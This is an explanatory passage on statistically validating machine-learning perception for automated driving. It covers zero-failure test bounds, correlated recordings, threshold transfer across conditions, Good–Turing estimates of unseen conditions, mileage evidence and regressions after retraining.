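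The weights P(i) can decide the result. The invented town car hit the pedestrian in 35% of encounters in low sun and almost never otherwise. In a city where 1 encounter in 1,000 happens in low sun, the guarantees hold in 99.965% of encounters. In a city with long east–west avenues, low sun might account for 1 encounter in 100, and the same car with the same network would meet its guarantees in only 99.65%. With an acceptance criterion of 99.9%, the car passes in the first city and fails in the second.

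Nobody fully knows these weights. They vary by city, season and hour, and they change over time. The weights of the rarest conditions are the hardest to estimate. For example, a team that has never recorded a reclining wheelchair has no count from which to calculate its frequency. Burton concludes that any measured failure rate only approximates the one in operation.

In practice, engineers calculate the failure rate by dividing the number of failed tests by the total number of tests, which gives every test the same weight. Equal weighting is correct only if conditions occur in the tests as often as they do on the road. A team that adds foggy scenes to find more failures has to give those scenes less weight when it calculates the rate.

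### Four categories of evidence

Burton sorts the evidence for a safety argument into four categories:

- Direct measurement of the failure rate comes closest to the acceptance formula, but the test inputs are never more than a small sample.
- Evaluation of the model's insufficiencies shows whether errors come singly or in runs, which conditions trigger them and how sensitive the model is to small changes. It helps engineers judge how far the measured rate applies to inputs they have not tested.
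- Evidence on measures during operation, such as a comparison with radar, adds the share of hazardous model errors that the rest of the system catches. Engineers call this share the diagnostic coverage.
- Evidence on measures during design covers the choice of training data, the architecture and the ODD. If the other evidence is not convincing, developers change one of these and measure again.

No single category of evidence would normally be enough, so the aim is to combine them to make the "leap of faith" from the evidence to the actual failure rate as small as possible.

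### The zero-failure bound

For direct measurement, a short calculation gives the least amount of testing that could ever be enough. Suppose a detector fails in a share α of independent encounters. The chance that it passes n of them without a failure is (1 − α)ⁿ. The testers want a detector this bad to pass with a probability of at most δ:

(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − α) ≤ ln δ. Because ln(1 − α) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

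n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

| Failure rate to rule out (α) | Independent tests without a failure, at δ = 5% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

At δ = 5%, n is about 3/α, so a limit ten times stricter needs ten times as many tests. Greater certainty adds far fewer tests. For a 1% limit, reducing δ from 5% to 1% raises the number only from 299 to 459. If δ stays at 5%, a single failure raises the number from 299 to 473, because there must then be enough tests to make it unlikely that a bad detector would fail at most once.

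Splitting the claim into one about the model and one about a radar check may save little testing. If the model fails in at most 0.1% of encounters and the radar check catches at least 90% of those failures, the system fails in at most 0.01%. Showing the first part takes 2,995 encounters without a model failure. To show the second, the radar check has to catch 29 model failures out of 29. If the model fails once in 1,000 encounters, collecting 29 failures takes about 29,000 encounters, almost as many as testing the whole system directly. Engineers can provoke failures on a track or in simulation instead, but then they have to argue that the radar check works equally well on natural failures.

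### Frames and recorded sequences

A camera recording ten frames a second produces 299 frames in about half a minute, but frames from one recording are not independent tests. If they all show the same woman on the same sunny pavement, the 299 results provide little more information than a single result would.

A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent frames a recording is worth:

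n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

Here n is the number of frames, m is the number of frames per sequence, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same sequence. The validation set of the nuScenes driving dataset has 6,019 frames in 150 scenes of about 20 seconds, or 40 frames, each. If the correlation is 0.1, these frames are equivalent to about 1,200 independent frames. If it is 0.5, they are equivalent to about 290, which is too few for a 1% limit.

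Unless the frames have been shown to be independent, the safe choice is to count each recorded sequence as one unit, as *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) recommends. Even this may overcount the independent units, because several nuScenes scenes can come from the same drive, with the same car, day and weather.

### Does a target met in one condition hold in another?

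Tests in clear weather do not show that a detector is good enough in rain. ISO 21448 includes an example of a statistical argument, but Patel and Jung point out that the argument assumes a single environment. They tested what happens when a detector that meets a target under one condition is used under another.

Their detector was an ensemble of four PointPillars networks, which find cars in lidar data. The networks had the same architecture but started training from different random weights. The ensemble reported a car only if at least three networks detected it. Each detection received two uncertainty values. The spatial value was higher when the networks' boxes for the car differed more, and the existence value was higher when the networks were less confident that there was a car. The system rejected every detection whose value was above a threshold.

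The target limited the average share of accepted detections in a frame that were wrong. Patel and Jung used data from one condition to choose a threshold, with a method that keeps this share below the limit with 95% probability. They then applied the same threshold to data from another condition and calculated a confidence interval for the share there. The target held in the new condition if the whole interval lay below the limit, and it failed if the whole interval lay above. Otherwise, the test was undecided.

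They chose thresholds in one condition and applied them in another, in both directions, for near and far cars, clear weather and rain, and nuScenes and the German dataset KITTI. Each dataset had its own trained ensemble, so the comparison between datasets changed the detector as well as the surroundings. They fixed three target limits in advance (1%, 0.1% and 0.01%) and two looser ones for exploration (5% and 10%). No condition had enough data to select a threshold for the 0.1% or 0.01% limit.

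That left 240 outcomes, from five random divisions of the same data. The test was conclusive in 168 of them when each frame counted as an independent unit, but in only 5 when each recorded sequence counted as one unit. All 5 were favourable and at the 10% limit. The zero-failure bound explains most of this difference. Selecting a threshold for the 1% limit takes at least 299 sequences, and testing it takes another 368 because the test uses a stricter error probability. NuScenes has 150 validation scenes and KITTI has 45 drives. Only 24 of the nuScenes scenes show rain in daylight, too few even for the 10% limit.

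The frame counts overstate the evidence, but they show what can go wrong. At the 1% limit, the target failed in all five divisions only when a threshold for the spatial value was moved from nuScenes to KITTI. Two changes in distance led to failures in some divisions, and moving from clear weather to rain did so only at the looser limits.

The table shows what changed in four of the moves. AUROC, the usual score for an uncertainty measure, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong detection gets a higher uncertainty value than a randomly chosen correct one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

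| Move | AUROC | Share of all detections that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | 0.915 → 0.845 | 34% → 76% |
| Near to far, nuScenes | 0.729 → 0.655 | 19% → 51% |
| Clear weather to rain, nuScenes | 0.844 → 0.856 | 33% → 42% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 0.749 → 0.905 | 35% → 55% |

In rain, AUROC rose slightly although wrong detections became more common. AUROC measures how well the uncertainty values separate wrong detections from correct ones, regardless of how many are wrong, so an engineer who watched only this score would have missed the problem. Suppose a threshold accepts 10% of the wrong detections and 60% of the correct ones in any weather. If 33 of 100 detections are wrong, the system accepts 3.3 wrong and 40.2 correct ones, so 7.6% of the accepted detections are wrong. If 42 are wrong, the share rises to 10.8%, and the system no longer meets a 10% limit.

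The spatial values separated correct from wrong detections better on KITTI than on nuScenes, but they were lower overall. The threshold from nuScenes was therefore too lenient on KITTI. At the 10% limit, it accepted about 25% of the wrong detections on KITTI, compared with 8% on nuScenes.

Even the thresholds that still met the 1% limit after a move kept at most 29% of the correct detections. Thresholds chosen in the condition where the system used them kept a median of at most 33%, so the move was not the main reason for the loss. Some thresholds met the limit by rejecting nearly every detection, because a frame with no accepted detections counts as having no wrong ones. Patel and Jung therefore call for a second target, for the share of cars whose detections reach the planner.

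The numbers are specific to these detectors, and the nuScenes networks had only about half of their planned training. The rainy scenes also differ from the clear ones in location and traffic, so the study does not prove that rain caused the change. The number of recordings needed for each condition is a more general result, and a team can calculate it before sending out a car. The stop-sign example in an earlier section had 1,728 combinations of weather, light and damage. With 299 sequences of 20 seconds for each combination, a 1% limit would take about 2,900 hours of suitable recordings, and a 0.01% limit would take about 288,000 hours. A fleet could record 2,900 hours fairly quickly if the conditions were common, but it would spend most of its time looking for the rare ones.

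### Conditions seen exactly once

Testing each condition on a list does not show how much the list leaves out. The Good-Turing method estimates this from the number of conditions that have appeared exactly once.

Suppose engineers record 500 independent trips and note the most difficult condition in each. They end up with a list of 40 conditions, 15 of which occurred on only one trip. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next trip brings a condition missing from the list is

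f₁ / n = 15 / 500 = 3%

where f₁ is the number of conditions seen once and n is the number of trips. To see why this works, take one trip out of the records and pretend that it is the next one. Its condition is new to the other 499 trips only if it occurred nowhere else. This is true of 15 of the 500 trips.

The estimate covers all new conditions, including harmless ones. If the detector fails in 1 of 50 new conditions, the 3% corresponds to a failure on about 1 trip in 1,700. The 1 in 50 failure rate has to come from a separate source.

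Small estimates are also unreliable. According to *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024), the guaranteed error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, so making it a hundred times smaller takes 10,000 times as many trips. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that no method can guarantee a small percentage error for every possible distribution. Good–Turing achieves this for heavy-tailed distributions, in which many rare conditions together make up a substantial share of the total. Road traffic probably has such a distribution.

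The result also depends on what counts as one condition. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) extended the method to conditions with too few examples and tried it on data from wearable motion sensors. When they divided 14 activities by sensor tilt and movement intensity, they got 78 states, and the share of under-represented states rose. With a still finer division, about 95% of the data belonged to states with fewer than five examples. They found the same percentage for the diagnoses in 275 hospital admissions.

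Almost any small dataset gives a high figure if the states are defined finely enough, so the match that Pal and colleagues take as a sign of a general problem is weak evidence for one. Their calculation also uses observed frequencies, which give no weight to states that never occurred. For a pedestrian detector, "person in a wheelchair" soon stops being new, but "man in a reclining wheelchair, moving backwards, in a grey coat" would be new on practically every occasion. The meaning of a Good–Turing estimate therefore depends on the list of conditions used, and engineers have to choose a level of detail that matches how the detector fails.

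### What mileage can and cannot show

The zero-failure bound also applies to miles driven. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* summarises the best-known calculation, from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (440 million kilometres) without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In the RAND study, *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock conclude that proving some reliability claims could take hundreds of billions of miles, and that test driving alone cannot provide the evidence before release.

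Other estimates differ because they are for different safety targets. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) lists RAND's estimate of 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement on human drivers, Volvo's of 5 billion for 50%, and the supplier Mobileye's of 30 billion for 99.9%. It criticises all three for using a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few.

Waymo's robotaxis have now driven such distances, with the company reporting 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Over that distance they had 55 fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would be expected to have, a reduction of 95%. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of about 50 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

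This is strong evidence that the cars have crashed less often than human drivers, but it does not show that few triggering conditions remain. Koopman (2018) illustrates the difference with two imaginary fleets that each meet an unsafe surprise every million miles.

| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Distance between two surprises of the same kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
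| Kinds seen in 1 billion test miles | Practically all, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Distance between surprises after fixing every kind seen | Practically unlimited | 1.01 million miles |

Both fleets have about 1,000 surprises during the test, so their failure rates don't distinguish them. The Good–Turing estimate does, because it uses the number of kinds of surprise that occurred exactly once. The first fleet has hardly any such kinds, while the second has about 990. Over a billion miles, that is one new kind every 1.01 million miles, which is exactly the rate that remains after all the repairs. A team should therefore record how often each kind of failure has occurred, as well as the total number of failures. If most failures are the first of their kind, fixing them one by one will barely make the cars safer.

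The test miles also have to be driven by the system that will be deployed. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an email discussion among safety engineers, warns that every software update and every change in the surroundings could invalidate earlier experience. A company that updates its software every few weeks would have to drive 275 million miles between updates to apply the RAND calculation strictly.

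### New errors after retraining

Retraining is an especially awkward update because it can change the output for any image. Training lowers the average loss, but as *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) explains, this does not constrain the model's output for any particular input.

*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) uses the term "negative flip" for an input that the old model handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate (NFR) is the share of all test inputs to which this happens. With the positive flip rate (PFR) for the opposite change, the error rates are related by

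new error rate = old error rate + NFR − PFR

Suppose the old detector misses 50 of 1,000 test pedestrians and the new one misses 40. The new detector may have found 10 of those 50 and lost none that the old one detected, or it may have found 40 and lost 30. The test report shows an error rate of 4% in both cases. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) gives a similar example, in which two updates lead to the same overall change, but one causes negative flips (inputs the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) on 1 of 10 inputs and the other on 3 of 10.

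*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that even inputs the old model classified with high confidence can flip. It studies models that learn additional classes, as a detector would if its developers added electric scooters. The proposed remedy protects the old classes, but the model may then learn the new ones less well.

*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) measured a large regression in a model that drives a car. Further training on failures raised the score for the target skill from 0.390 to 0.796, but the loss on validation data rose by 41.3%, which the paper interprets as substantial degradation on the original tasks. The rise in loss cannot be converted directly into a number of new errors, and this was one of several training settings. Still, the target score alone would not have revealed the regression.

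Sometimes retraining does not even fix the original problem. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman cites a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses.

Developers can at least rerun old recordings on the new model, which is far cheaper than driving the miles again. To show with 95% confidence that the new model fails on fewer than 0.1% of the sequences the old model got right, they need to test 2,995 independent sequences of this kind without a failure. They should also compare the two models on each subset of the data, because the average over all pedestrians would barely change if the new model stopped detecting wheelchair users.

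A test set loses its value, however, if developers keep using it to choose between versions. Suppose they train 20 versions that each fail independently in 1% of sequences. The chance that a given version passes 299 sequences without a failure is 5%, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does is 64%. If developers choose that version, it will have a perfect test record but still fail in 1% of sequences. Patel and Jung avoided this problem by selecting thresholds on one part of the data and testing them on another.

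### Statistical proof or a structured argument?

Everyone in this debate accepts that testing cannot cover every input, but they disagree about how much the case for release must rely on measured failure rates.

One contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* defends the RAND calculation because it exposes wishful thinking. Even under the best conditions, with nothing changing during the test, the required distances are enormous, so anyone who claims great safety after a short test is claiming too much. Patel and Jung argue similarly that when a single component meets a performance target in one condition, this counts as evidence for another condition only after a test there. An argument without such tests can sound convincing and still be wrong, as the fog crashes involving Tesla's monitor suggest.

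The opposing argument is that the required testing can't be completed before release, so other evidence is also needed. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if triggering conditions have a heavy tail, finding enough of the unknown hazardous scenarios for high confidence may be economically infeasible, even if all the evidence from dealing with known hazards suggests that the car is safe enough to release. The paper supports combining improvement during development with monitoring in the field. Waymo takes a similar position in practice. It describes its mileage data as retrospective and judges readiness for the road by its safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence.

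The same contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* suggests combining the two by calculating how much test driving adds to developers' existing confidence. For example, suppose good engineering evidence makes them 90% sure that a detector fails in only 0.01% of encounters, and the only alternative is a failure rate of 1%. By Bayes' rule, 299 encounters without a failure raise their confidence from 90% to 99.4%. If they had been only 50% sure, the same tests would raise it to about 95%. This takes far fewer tests than the 29,956 in the table, but only because the calculation starts from their earlier confidence and rules out all failure rates in between. If the engineering evidence didn't cover wheelchair users, the 90% was too high, and 299 encounters are unlikely to correct it.

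This approach seems the most defensible, provided developers state where their initial confidence comes from. Burton, working from safety engineering, similarly concludes that statistical arguments about remaining failure rates are unavoidable for machine learning, but credible only with an understanding of what causes the failures.

Field monitoring can supply evidence that testing before release cannot. A fleet that drives 271 million miles will encounter, on average, two or three instances of a condition that occurs once in 100 million miles. But if the condition occurs once in 100 billion miles, the fleet has only about a 0.3% chance of encountering it. Koopman doubts that anyone will solve this problem by training in the foreseeable future, and sees remote human assistants as essential for situations the car does not understand. The car must then recognise that it needs help, which is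 the same difficulty that runtime monitors face.

Monitoring also has to cover more than crashes. Koopman argues that aviation would never have become as safe as it is if engineers had waited for planes to crash before fixing problems. A near miss is just as informative as a crash, but a car that never detected the pedestrian it nearly hit may have no record of it. Finding such cases takes a second sensor, a later detection of the same person, or human review of the recordings.
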